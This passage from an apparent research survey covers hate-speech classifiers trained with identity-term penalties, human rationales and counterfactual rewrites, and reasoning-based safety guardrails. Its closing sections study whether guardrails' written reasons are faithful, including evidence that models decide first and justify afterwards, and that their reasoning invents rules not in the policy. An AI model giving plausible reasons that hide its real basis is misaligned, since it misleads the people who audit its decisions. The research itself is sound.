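| Labels only | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Squared error | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| Absolute error | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Huber loss | 1.90 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.36 |
| Order loss | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Four of the five penalties made the differences larger on all three datasets. A likely reason is that Joshi and colleagues marked identity terms as unimportant and every other word as important. Squared error then raises the attribution of "the" as strongly as it lowers that of "gay". Binary cross-entropy, in the form they print, skips words marked as unimportant, so it doesn't penalize identity terms. Order loss only requires the other words to score at least as high as the highest-scoring identity term. Liu and Avci's penalty avoids the problem because it doesn't constrain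 the other words.

Even the order loss result is incomplete, because the appendix gives no false negative rates. Accuracy on Gab rose from 89.4% to 92.8% with the order loss, but only about 8% of Kennedy and colleagues' Gab training posts were hateful. When so few posts are hateful, a classifier can reduce its false positives and raise its accuracy by flagging fewer posts, hateful or not. Each result is also an average of only three runs.

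### Human rationales for hateful posts

The rationales in HateXplain mark the words that made annotators consider a post hateful or offensive, whereas lists of identity terms specify words a classifier should ignore. Mathew and colleagues trained BERT to match its attention to these rationales and reported less bias against the groups that the posts target. Eilertsen and colleagues used squared error to train one attention head, in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, on the same rationales. Both studies tested their HateXplain-trained classifiers only on held-out posts from that dataset, so neither measured how well these classifiers would work on another platform.

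The studies measure bias with three scores, each based on the chance that the classifier rates a toxic post as more toxic than a normal one. A score of 0.5 matches random guessing, and 1 is perfect. The subgroup score compares toxic and normal posts that mention the same group. The false-alarm score compares normal posts that mention the group with toxic posts that do not, so it is low if the group's name alone raises the toxicity rating. The missed-harm score compares toxic posts that mention the group with normal posts that do not.

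The table also gives an overlap score, based on how often the model's highlighted words and the human rationale overlap by more than half. One method in the table is by Kim, Lee and Sohn, who hid parts of the human rationales, trained BERT to fill them in, and then trained it to classify posts.

| Model | Macro F1 | Overlap | Subgroup | False alarms | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Mathew and colleagues | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
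| The same with rationales | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| BERT, Kim, Lee and Sohn | 0.699 | 0.141 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
| BERT, Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.671 | 0.019 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.817 |
| The same with rationales | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

Eilertsen and colleagues raised overlap to 0.539, from a previous best of 0.222 for a recurrent network. Their macro F1 was only slightly higher than the 0.674 of Mathew and colleagues' plain BERT, and their subgroup score was lower than BERT's, at 0.714 compared with 0.762. The rationales appear to have made the classifier less fair, and Eilertsen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off.

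But their own BERT had a subgroup score of 0.717 before they added any rationales, so the difference must come mostly from something else in the two setups. The same applies to the apparent improvement in missed harm. When they varied only the weight of the penalty, the missed-harm score was 0.817 without rationales and 0.819 at the weight they chose. On English posts, then, the penalty had little effect on which posts the model classified correctly, though it greatly changed what the model highlighted.

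This is unsurprising, because they applied the penalty by training only one of the 144 attention heads in their version of BERT to copy the rationales. Every other head they tried in the same layer gave nearly the same result, with overlap between 0.528 and 0.551. Evidently, one head can learn to highlight the right words while the others continue to classify posts as before. Removing the highlighted words also lowered the model's confidence by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 for Mathew and colleagues' BERT.

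Mathew and colleagues found the reverse. All three bias scores improved, but overlap fell from 0.130 to 0.120, and a more lenient word-by-word measure of agreement fell from 0.497 to 0.411. Kim, Lee and Sohn's model had the best bias scores in the table but an overlap of only 0.141. Training on rationales may well have reduced bias in both cases, but closer agreement with the rationales, at least as measured by attention weights, cannot explain the reduction. None of the studies in this group trained a model on shuffled rationales, which would have shown whether it mattered which words the rationales marked.

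Eilertsen and colleagues found some evidence that a heavier penalty makes classifiers worse on the Portuguese comments in HateBRXplain, where the training and test data again came from the same source. As they raised the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 20, the subgroup score fell from 0.920 to 0.869, while macro F1 fell less, from 0.916 to 0.902. The test set has about 700 comments, so part of the decline could be chance.

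They also report that macro F1 on HateXplain rises from 0.682 to 0.796 when the 335 test posts that reviewers considered problematic are removed. The reviewers had looked only at posts the model got wrong, so removing some of those posts was bound to raise the score. The labels may understate the model's quality, but to measure by how much, reviewers would also have to check the posts it got right.

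### Rewritten posts on HateCheck and on real posts

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests for specific weaknesses that an overall score would hide. The researchers chose which abilities to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society organizations. They wrote 2,563 hateful cases and 1,165 harmless ones, and many of the harmless cases share words with the hateful ones.

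Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested classifiers trained partly on rewritten posts. They tested them out-of-distribution, on HateCheck and on real posts from other datasets that contained identity terms or gender words. The hate speech training data was half original posts and half rewrites by experts. For sexism, the only rewrites were sexist posts made harmless, so the training data was half sexist originals, a quarter harmless originals and a quarter rewrites.

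| Task and test data | Training data for BERT | Macro F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Originals | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | With rewrites | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Hate speech, real posts | Originals | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Hate speech, real posts | With rewrites | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Originals | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
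| Sexism, HateCheck | With rewrites | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Sexism, real posts | Originals | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Sexism, real posts | With rewrites | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

F1 rose in every test, but false positives fell only for hate speech on HateCheck. On the real posts about hate, the rewrites led to about 61 more false positives among 865 harmless posts and 125 fewer misses among 625 hateful ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a platform weighs a wrongly removed post against hate that stays up. Sen and colleagues emphasize the false positives because the people affected are often members of minorities describing or protesting abuse.

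Some of this change comes from the classifier flagging more posts. A classifier that flagged posts at random would have false positive and false negative rates that add up to 1. For sexism on HateCheck, the two rates add up to 0.89 with originals and 0.90 with rewrites, so the rewrites did not make the classifier better at telling the classes apart, even though F1 rose. On real posts, however, the sum fell from 0.80 to 0.70 for sexism and from 0.80 to 0.67 for hate speech.

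The large gain on HateCheck also calls for caution. Vidgen and Waseem, two of HateCheck's creators, helped create the dataset that supplied the hate speech rewrites, so similar ideas about which contrasts matter may have shaped both, although the test cases and the training posts are different texts. Results on the real posts may instead look worse than they should. The annotators of those posts followed different guidelines from those behind the training data, so some of the false alarms may be disagreements about the definition of hate.

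### Why edits to identity words backfire

Editors who reversed the verdict of film reviews did not change the genre, which removed the link between genre and verdict. The easiest way to make a sexist post non-sexist is often to delete the gender word, which strengthens the link between that word and the sexist label.

Suppose a training set has 100 sexist posts, all of which mention women, and 100 harmless posts, 40 of which mention women. A post that mentions women then has a 71% chance of being sexist (100 out of 140). Suppose editors replace half of the harmless posts with harmless rewrites of sexist ones. If they deleted the gender word every time, only 20 harmless posts mention women, and the chance rises to 83%. If they kept the word and changed the attitude, 70 harmless posts mention women, and the chance falls to 59%. If they made half the edits each way, it is 69%.

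Deleting the gender word also leaves the hostile words in both versions, so the classifier learns to give those words little weight, as Joshi and He's analysis of incomplete edits predicts. The classifier might then flag a post that praises female teachers.

Sen and colleagues tested the explanation by training separate classifiers on edits to identity or gender words, on more general edits such as adding a negation, and on an equal mixture of the two. BERT trained on edits to identity words had the highest false positive rate on HateCheck for both hate speech and sexism. The mixture reduced false positives for hate speech without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on real posts.

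Mixing kinds of edits helps because each kind corrects a mistake the classifier could learn from another. Edits that change the attitude but keep the group show that naming a group isn't enough to make a text hate speech, and those that change the group but keep the attitude show that hostility alone isn't enough either. About 55% of the hate speech rewrites changed words that express emotion. This probably explains why BERT trained on the rewrites correctly classified sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful, when the classifier trained on the originals had flagged them.

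### Rewrites by people and by older language models

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen and colleagues asked whether language models could replace the human editors. They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data with rewrites by people, ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5), Flan-T5 or Polyjuice. They then tested it on HateCheck and on datasets from other sources, four for hate speech and three for sexism.

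Human rewrites gave the best average result for hate speech, and a mix of human and machine rewrites gave the best result for sexism. ChatGPT's rewrites came close in both tasks. Training on human rewrites lowered F1 on data from the original source, which is consistent with the classifier relying less on shortcuts. The other two generators produced poor training data, mainly because the original label often still applied to their rewrites. For example, Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", and the new sentence was labeled as not sexist in the training set.

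In the sample the researchers checked by hand, 57% of the machine rewrites for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech failed to change the label. ChatGPT's failure rates were lower, at 14% and 42%, so Flan-T5 and Polyjuice together must have failed about 79% of the time for sexism and 84% for hate speech. ChatGPT also refused some requests to make a harmless post hateful. The researchers tried to filter out these refusals, but a few remained in the training data with the label "hate", including one that urged everyone to communicate with kindness and respect.

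These generators are several generations old, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest. Labels still need checking, because Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models failed to change the label of many film-review sentences. A more capable generator wouldn't by itself prevent the problem with identity words. It would strengthen the shortcut further if it deleted gender words from sexist posts more reliably than ChatGPT did.

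The case for training on rewrites at all has also weakened. ChatGPT, given only a few examples and no further training, often did better than the trained classifiers, especially on HateCheck. It did poorly on a sexism dataset published after its release, so the researchers suspected that its training data included the older test sets. Wang and Song later tested newer language models that scored above 95% on HateCheck, but that test is old and public, so it may be in those models' training data too.

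### Concepts and rules

Concept-based classifiers use judgments about the whole post instead of marked words. In the model by Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, a language model scores each post on a set of adjectives, and a small classifier uses those scores to label the post. The model had an average macro F1 of 0.69 on five datasets in several languages, from platforms including Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. It did better than the most recent published results on four of the five datasets.

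An adjective can describe a post that contains no telltale word, which is an advantage over rationales, but it can also hide a shortcut. If the language model rates a sentence as more hostile when it mentions Muslims than when it mentions Lutherans, the small classifier will use the difference as evidence. Benchmark scores cannot reveal this, but researchers could test for it by swapping group names and checking whether the adjective scores change.

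Eilertsen and colleagues describe two other designs that are closer to how moderators apply a policy. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata trained a model to find the parts of a post that fill certain roles, such as the target and the protected characteristic. A fixed procedure then uses the filled roles to determine whether the post is, for example, dehumanizing. Clarke and colleagues trained a model to match posts to written rules and to examples of each rule, so a moderator can see which rule led to a decision. Both designs make it easier to see why a classifier flagged a post, but the model can still use a shortcut to fill a role or pick a rule.

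### When no word carries the reason

Penalties on identity terms suit some definitions of harm better than others. The Wikipedia annotators labeled a comment toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. By that definition, "You are a moronic [identity]" is toxic whatever the identity, so a classifier loses little by ignoring it. Hate speech policies usually depend on the target. A policy may allow calling politicians vermin but prohibit calling refugees vermin, and a classifier that ignores the group cannot apply that rule. Kennedy and colleagues similarly argue that a model should use identity terms together with their context rather than ignore them.

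The same words can also justify different labels. Resck and colleagues left offensive posts out of their main HateXplain experiments because the rationales for offensive and hateful posts were too hard to tell apart. In an example from Eilertsen and colleagues, a post compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators labeled it hateful and marked words including "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes". Training on rationales moved the model's attention to the comparison and raised the probability it assigned to hate speech from 7% to 39%, but the model still classified the post as offensive rather than hateful.

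Another example from Eilertsen and colleagues begins by telling someone to go back to where they came from, and ends "but I don't hate all immigrants". Plain BERT attended most to "you", "go" and "back", while the attention head they trained on rationales put 84% of its weight on "hate" and "all". They present this as an improvement, but the demand to go back is arguably the hateful part, and the denial makes it worse. Whether the new attention is better depends on which reading is correct, and a rationale is not enough to decide that.

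Quoting a marked word can reverse its meaning. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the HateCheck tests to ten more languages, includes counter speech that quotes or refers to hate in order to oppose it. If an annotator highlights the quoted abuse, a classifier trained to attend to those words learns nothing about the reply that makes the post acceptable. A pair made of a post and its rewrite handles this case better, because an editor can keep the quotation and change the reply from condemnation to agreement.

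Irony is harder, since the words may be the same in both readings. "Yes, refugees are clearly ruining this country" could be a sincere complaint or a joke about people who complain. Reclaimed slurs raise the same difficulty, because whether a post is abusive may depend on who wrote it. Eilertsen and colleagues' model put over 99% of its attention on the slur in one friendly greeting and still correctly classified the post as harmless, so the slur cannot be the reason for that decision. *Multilingual HateCheck* leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalents, so good results on it are not evidence that a model can handle them.

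No form of supervision can solve such cases if the classifier's only input is the text. Suppose 100 people post the same sentence, and it is hateful from 70 of them and friendly from the other 30. The classifier must give all 100 posts the same score, and cross-entropy is lowest when that score is 0.7. If it flags the sentence, it wrongly flags 30 friendly posts, and if it doesn't, it misses 70 hateful ones. More rationales or rewrites would not change these numbers. Developers would have to give the classifier other information, such as the conversation around the post or what the speaker has said about themselves, which raises privacy questions.

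Understanding some posts requires knowledge that isn't in the text. Kennedy and colleagues cite one that mentions the criticism of Donald Trump for insulting Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds, "He was simply speaking the truth." The second sentence contains no abusive words and mentions no group, but it endorses the insult in the first. An annotator could highlight both sentences, but that would mark nearly the whole post and give the classifier almost no information. A concept label such as "endorses an insult to a group" would describe the reason exactly, but the classifier would still have to infer that the label applies.

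## Language models that write reasons before classifying

A language model can write a reason before it gives a verdict, so developers can train it on written reasons instead of marked words. Much of the recent work concerns guardrails, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's incoming requests and its answers for harm.

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the model to continue each input x with a reason r and then a verdict y, using the loss

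L = −Σₜ log P(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − log P(y | x, r)

where rₜ is token t of the reason. Both terms are ordinary cross-entropy. The method needs no attribution scores, because the reason is part of the model's output.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained models to write reasons before giving a verdict, using 127,000 examples containing 460,000 reasoning steps. They then trained the models further on hard examples to favor reasons that end in the correct verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama Guard 3, a guardrail of the same size that gives only a verdict, by an average of 20.84% in F1. The two models also had different training data, so this gap does not measure how much the reasons contributed.

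A stronger model usually writes the reasons. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 each example with its correct label and asked it to explain the label. They read 100 of the results and found repetition, excessive length and explicit references to the label, so they filtered the data and regenerated the bad reasons. Reasons produced this way justify an answer the writer already had, so they don't record how anyone reached it.

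### One pipeline from policy to verdict

Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, describe a recent pipeline from the bank Capital One. Its guardrail receives an input and a list of written policies, and decides whether the input violates each one. The researchers trained it in six steps:

1. A language model turns each category of harm in several public datasets into a number of written policies with different scope and wording.
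2. A program pairs each input with policies for its own category and for other categories, about five or six in total.
3. One model writes a reason and a verdict for each pair, and another scores them on five criteria, including logic and correctness. Three models also judge each pair, and the pair counts as hard if they often disagree.
4. A program removes pairs until the shares of violations and hard cases are close to set targets.
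5. The researchers fine-tune a small model on 13,008 inputs. Each input appears three times: with verdicts only, with reasons for every policy, and with reasons for the hard policies only.
6. They continue with reinforcement learning on 3,500 inputs. The model makes 16 attempts at each one, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

In the last step, the score depends on whether the reason helped. If the model writes a reason, the program also runs it on the same pair without a reason and compares the two answers.

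| Verdict with a reason | Verdict without a reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right (hard pair) | +1.0 |
| Right | Right (easy pair) | +0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

A correct verdict without a reason scores 1.0, so the model loses 0.2 by explaining an easy case. Another language model rates each reason from 1 to 5, and the rating scales the score. If a reason corrects a wrong verdict, for example, a top rating raises the score from 1.5 to 2.25. A high rating never reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict.

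When Kazemi Rad and colleagues left out the comparison, the model soon wrote reasons for nearly every policy. With both the comparison and the ratings, it wrote reasons for 37% of policies and was about as accurate.

People played almost no part in making the training reasons or verdicts. One annotator reviewed 82 of the reasons to check the model that scores them. In 76 cases, the annotator and the model agreed on whether the final verdict was correct, but the published agreement statistics imply that both judged it wrong in only three. The check therefore gives little evidence of how many wrong verdicts the scoring model accepts.

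### The same model with and without reasons

Sreedhar and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset, one with labels alone and one with labels and reasons. They tested both versions on seven safety benchmarks, one of which came from the same source as the training data, and on two benchmarks with policies the model had not seen.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) made the same comparison on the GuardReasoner data, with three training runs per method and 13 test sets. *AdaGuard* trained its model, based on Gemma 4 E4B, once and then ran it in both modes. The table gives F1 from all three studies.

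| Model | Tests | Verdict only | Reason, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety benchmarks | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | New policies | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Safety benchmarks | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| T5-base | Safety benchmarks | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Safety benchmarks | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | New policies | 86.6 | 88.2 |

Reasons changed the scores on standard benchmarks by less than one point for every model except T5, which is older and much smaller. Na also trained a 395-million-parameter encoder, a model like BERT, on labels alone. It scored 82.9, higher than the released GuardReasoner models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, although the encoder's more modern pretraining may have helped.

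Reasons helped more when policies were unlike those in the training data. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 rose from 81.8 to 88.2 on the CoSA benchmark, whose policies can contradict what a guardrail learned in training, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. On the other benchmark, whose policies were closer to the training data, F1 rose only from 87.1 to 87.6. Writing a reason may help the model apply the policy it is given instead of what it learned in training.

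A model trained to write reasons may keep some of the benefit when it gives only verdicts. Sreedhar and colleagues trained another model with reasons in half of its examples. When it gave only verdicts, it scored 84.7 on the safety benchmarks, compared with 83.2 for the model trained on labels alone. On new policies, it scored 85.5 without reasons and 86.8 with them. They report no repeated training runs for these models. In a separate test, reasoning models trained on four different samples of 5,000 examples had a standard deviation of about half a point on the safety benchmarks, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

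They also found that 5,000 examples with reasons worked about as well as the full training set, so *GuardReasoner*'s large collection may be bigger than necessary. They describe this result as better data efficiency than ordinary training, but their main comparison has no model trained on 5,000 labels alone, so it does not show that reasons reduce the number of labels a guardrail needs.

Reinforcement learning has had mixed results. Sreedhar and colleagues tried it on difficult examples, and overall F1 fell. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), writing reasons before the verdict could lead the model away from the right answer until reinforcement learning corrected this. The final system still gives the verdict before the explanation, for speed, so the explanation cannot influence the verdict.

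### The price in time and false alarms

Reported delays from writing reasons vary widely. Sreedhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.019 seconds per item when the model gave only a verdict. Writing full reasons of about 300 tokens added 170.7% to that time, and writing one-sentence reasons added 34.9%. The one-sentence version did as well as the full one on the safety benchmarks but scored 2.4 points lower on new policies. Their server processed many items at once, which keeps the average time per item low even if each person waits longer.

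*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured how long guardrails take to reach a single verdict. A reasoning guardrail took about 10 seconds to write 238 tokens, while a guardrail that gave only labels took 68 milliseconds and was more accurate on chatbot answers.

Na estimates that reasoning takes about 100 times as much computation as the small encoder. The formula counts a full pass over the input for every token written, but servers normally store earlier calculations and process only the new token, so the true ratio should be much smaller. The delay from reasoning is harder to avoid, because the model has to write the tokens one after another.

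Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. At low effort it took 8 seconds per item and had an average F1 of 90.5. At high effort it took 63 seconds and scored 82.0.

Writing reasons first can also make a classifier miss more harmful texts when false positives must be rare, a problem that average accuracy does not show. A platform that checks millions of harmless messages may tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%, so it raises the threshold until the rate is that low. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) applied this limit to a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on the GuardReasoner data. The model caught 40.0% of harmful texts when it gave only verdicts and 13.8% when it wrote reasons first.

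Suppose a platform receives a million harmless messages and 10,000 harmful ones. If the model writes reasons and uses the default threshold, then at its average rates it would catch 7,690 harmful messages and wrongly flag 153,000 harmless ones. With the stricter threshold, it would wrongly flag 10,000 harmless messages and catch 1,380 harmful ones, compared with 4,000 caught if it gave only verdicts.

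This is probably because the score comes from the model's probability for the word "unsafe". Once the model has written several sentences arguing that a message is unsafe, that word is almost certain to follow, even if the argument is wrong. Most scores are therefore close to 0 or 1, so no threshold can separate confident mistakes from correct verdicts. Na found the same weakness in GuardReasoner, which caught 10.1% of harmful texts at this false positive rate, compared with 44.8% for the encoder.

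Chegini and colleagues found that writing reasons still raised overall accuracy, by up to 11.1% in fine-tuned models. On the safety task, that comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning, because fine-tuning had made the model slightly less accurate when it answered without a reason. On a related task, detecting answers that a source does not support, averaging the scores produced with and without reasons kept most of the advantages of each, but required running the model twice.

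### Changing the policy by editing text

An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from labeled examples, so changing the policy means relabeling examples and training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that receive the policy as text along with each post. A game forum, for example, could write a policy about discussing cheats and revise it the same day. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) accompanies a set of ready-made policies that developers can give to these models.

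When a model classifies by following a written policy, the reasons are in the policy instead of in the training examples. The policy gives the general rule behind all the labels, including its exceptions, rather than a separate rationale for each label. People have to write it only once, and editing it requires no new training examples.

Developers still need to label some posts to check whether an edit had the intended effect. At the labeling speed used in the earlier cost estimates, labeling 500 test posts under a new policy would take about 20 hours, compared with 787 hours for a dataset of 20,148 posts.

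These models shift the expense from training to daily use. At 8 seconds per post, checking a million posts a day one at a time would require 94 machines, each with the four processors Kazemi Rad and colleagues used. Processing posts in batches would reduce that number considerably, but the cost would still grow with every post, whereas annotation is a one-time cost for each policy.

Accuracy is also a limitation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model judged each text under several policies and got credit only if every judgment was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was based on. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would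 also score about 46%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than these models.

In *SafePyramid* (2026), nearly all models did worse when a policy's rules had exceptions and conditions, and worse still when the policy used an unfamiliar framework. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, scored 54.2% on the main measure. The larger safeguard model scored 23.6% when given the whole policy and 52.4% when given one rule at a time. It evidently could apply many of the rules separately but not together. Checking them separately, however, requires a query for each rule.

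A guardrail can also base its verdicts on a general notion of harm instead of the policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by deleting only the rule that an input violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The test is like a contrast set, but it changes the policy instead of the post.

When the rule that an input broke was removed, Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and its version that reasons first did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized guardrail trained to read policies, did so in only 36%. DynaGuard was therefore using a shortcut. In its training data, inputs that break a rule usually look harmful, and it kept flagging such inputs after the rule was gone.

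The reasoning version's higher figure is good evidence that writing a reason can make a model rely more on the policy. The 64% is harder to interpret because Qwen3-4B missed many violations even with the full policy and may simply tend to answer "safe".

Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%.

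### Whether the written reason is the real one

A model that writes "this post demeans a religious group" may have flagged the post because of the group's name. Na tested whether GuardReasoner's reasons influence its verdicts by having it write new reasons for the same inputs. The majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of the inputs.

Na also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect the verdict at the moment the model gives it. When Na applied it to the state near the start of the reason, the probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was already 0.67, the same as at the end. Na concludes that the model decides first and then writes a justification.

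Neither result settles the question. Stable verdicts are compatible with real reasoning, because a careful person who thought through the same post several times would also usually reach the same verdict. And an average can stay the same while individual cases change in opposite directions.

In other experiments, verdicts did change as the model wrote. Chegini and colleagues stopped models after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99%. On average, across false alarms, it rose steadily during the reasoning. The average had to end high because it included only cases that ended in a false alarm, but it would also have started high if the models had already decided.

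At the end of training in *AdaGuard*, writing a reason corrected a wrong verdict for about 23% of the policies the model selected for reasoning and made a correct verdict wrong for about 17%. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the model generates each answer partly at random. Together with Na's results, these figures suggest that the verdict is often fixed before the model writes its reason on easy inputs, but not on hard ones.

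When writing a reason changes the verdict, the stated reason may not be what changed it, because the extra tokens also give the model more computation, which it could use in ways the words do not describe. A more direct test is to alter the reason and see whether the verdict changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

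A model can satisfy a penalty on top-layer attention while still relying on a forbidden word, and the training loss has the same weakness. If the reason is 300 tokens long and the verdict is one token, more than 99% of the terms in the loss reward the model for imitating the teacher's text. None of these terms controls how the model chooses which reason to write. The model could lean toward "hateful" because the text contains "gay", write a fluent paragraph about demeaning language, and then give the verdict that follows from that paragraph. The verdict would still depend on the shortcut, through the reason.

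A classifier trained by reinforcement learning on its verdicts can still rely on a shortcut, whatever reasons it writes, because a shortcut that works throughout the training data earns full reward. Rewarding reasons that another model rates highly could make this worse, since a model that has only the text can judge whether a reason is plausible but not whether the classifier used it. *AdaGuard* improves on this by rewarding a reason for its effect on the verdict, but it does not check whether the reason's content produced that effect.

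OpenAI did not directly train its safeguard models' reasoning to look a particular way, because it wants the reasoning to remain useful for understanding the models' decisions. As a result, the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the developer's policy. A moderator who reads only the reasoning could mistake such a rule for one of the platform's own.

Some newer guardrails save time by reasoning in internal states instead of words. The model in *LPG* uses ten such states, then writes only its verdict and the numbers of the violated rules. It runs about 11 times as fast as the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) adds a way to produce a written reason afterwards on request. These reconstructions closely resemble what the teacher model wrote, with similarity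 scores from 0.83 to 0.89. This resemblance makes the reasons plausible, but the small model may have reached its verdicts differently.

Researchers have begun to build tests specifically for moderation. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that a guardrail's reason should be based on the policy and its verdict should follow from the reason. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores explanations of hate speech partly by whether the words they quote affected the decision. Swapping the name of the group in a post, as Wang and Song did, would be a useful addition to these tests.

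### What OpenAI uses in its products

OpenAI developed the approach behind gpt-oss-safeguard for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. Humans therefore supplied verdicts and written policies. OpenAI's description of this training mentions no marked words or other human rationales.

In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner then examines only that content. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users do not have to wait. For a new product, OpenAI often begins with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computation.

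In such a system, the small classifier's shortcuts still matter. If it selects a harmless post because of an identity term, Safety Reasoner can clear the post, using some extra computation. If it overlooks hatred expressed in polite words, the post never reaches Safety Reasoner. If the small classifier selects 95% of harmful posts and the reasoning model recognizes 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and a better reasoning model could not raise this above 95%. Developers therefore lower the small classifier's threshold so that it selects more posts, but this helps only if the harmful posts it missed scored just below the old threshold.

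OpenAI says traditional classifiers, including those in its public moderation service, are built from thousands of manually selected examples. Capital One's pipeline replaces most of that manual work with synthetic data, using models to write the policies, reasons and verdicts. Kazemi Rad and colleagues present the result as a guardrail for business applications, but they tested it on policies from the same pipeline that produced its training policies. They say the next step is to test it on policies from real deployments.
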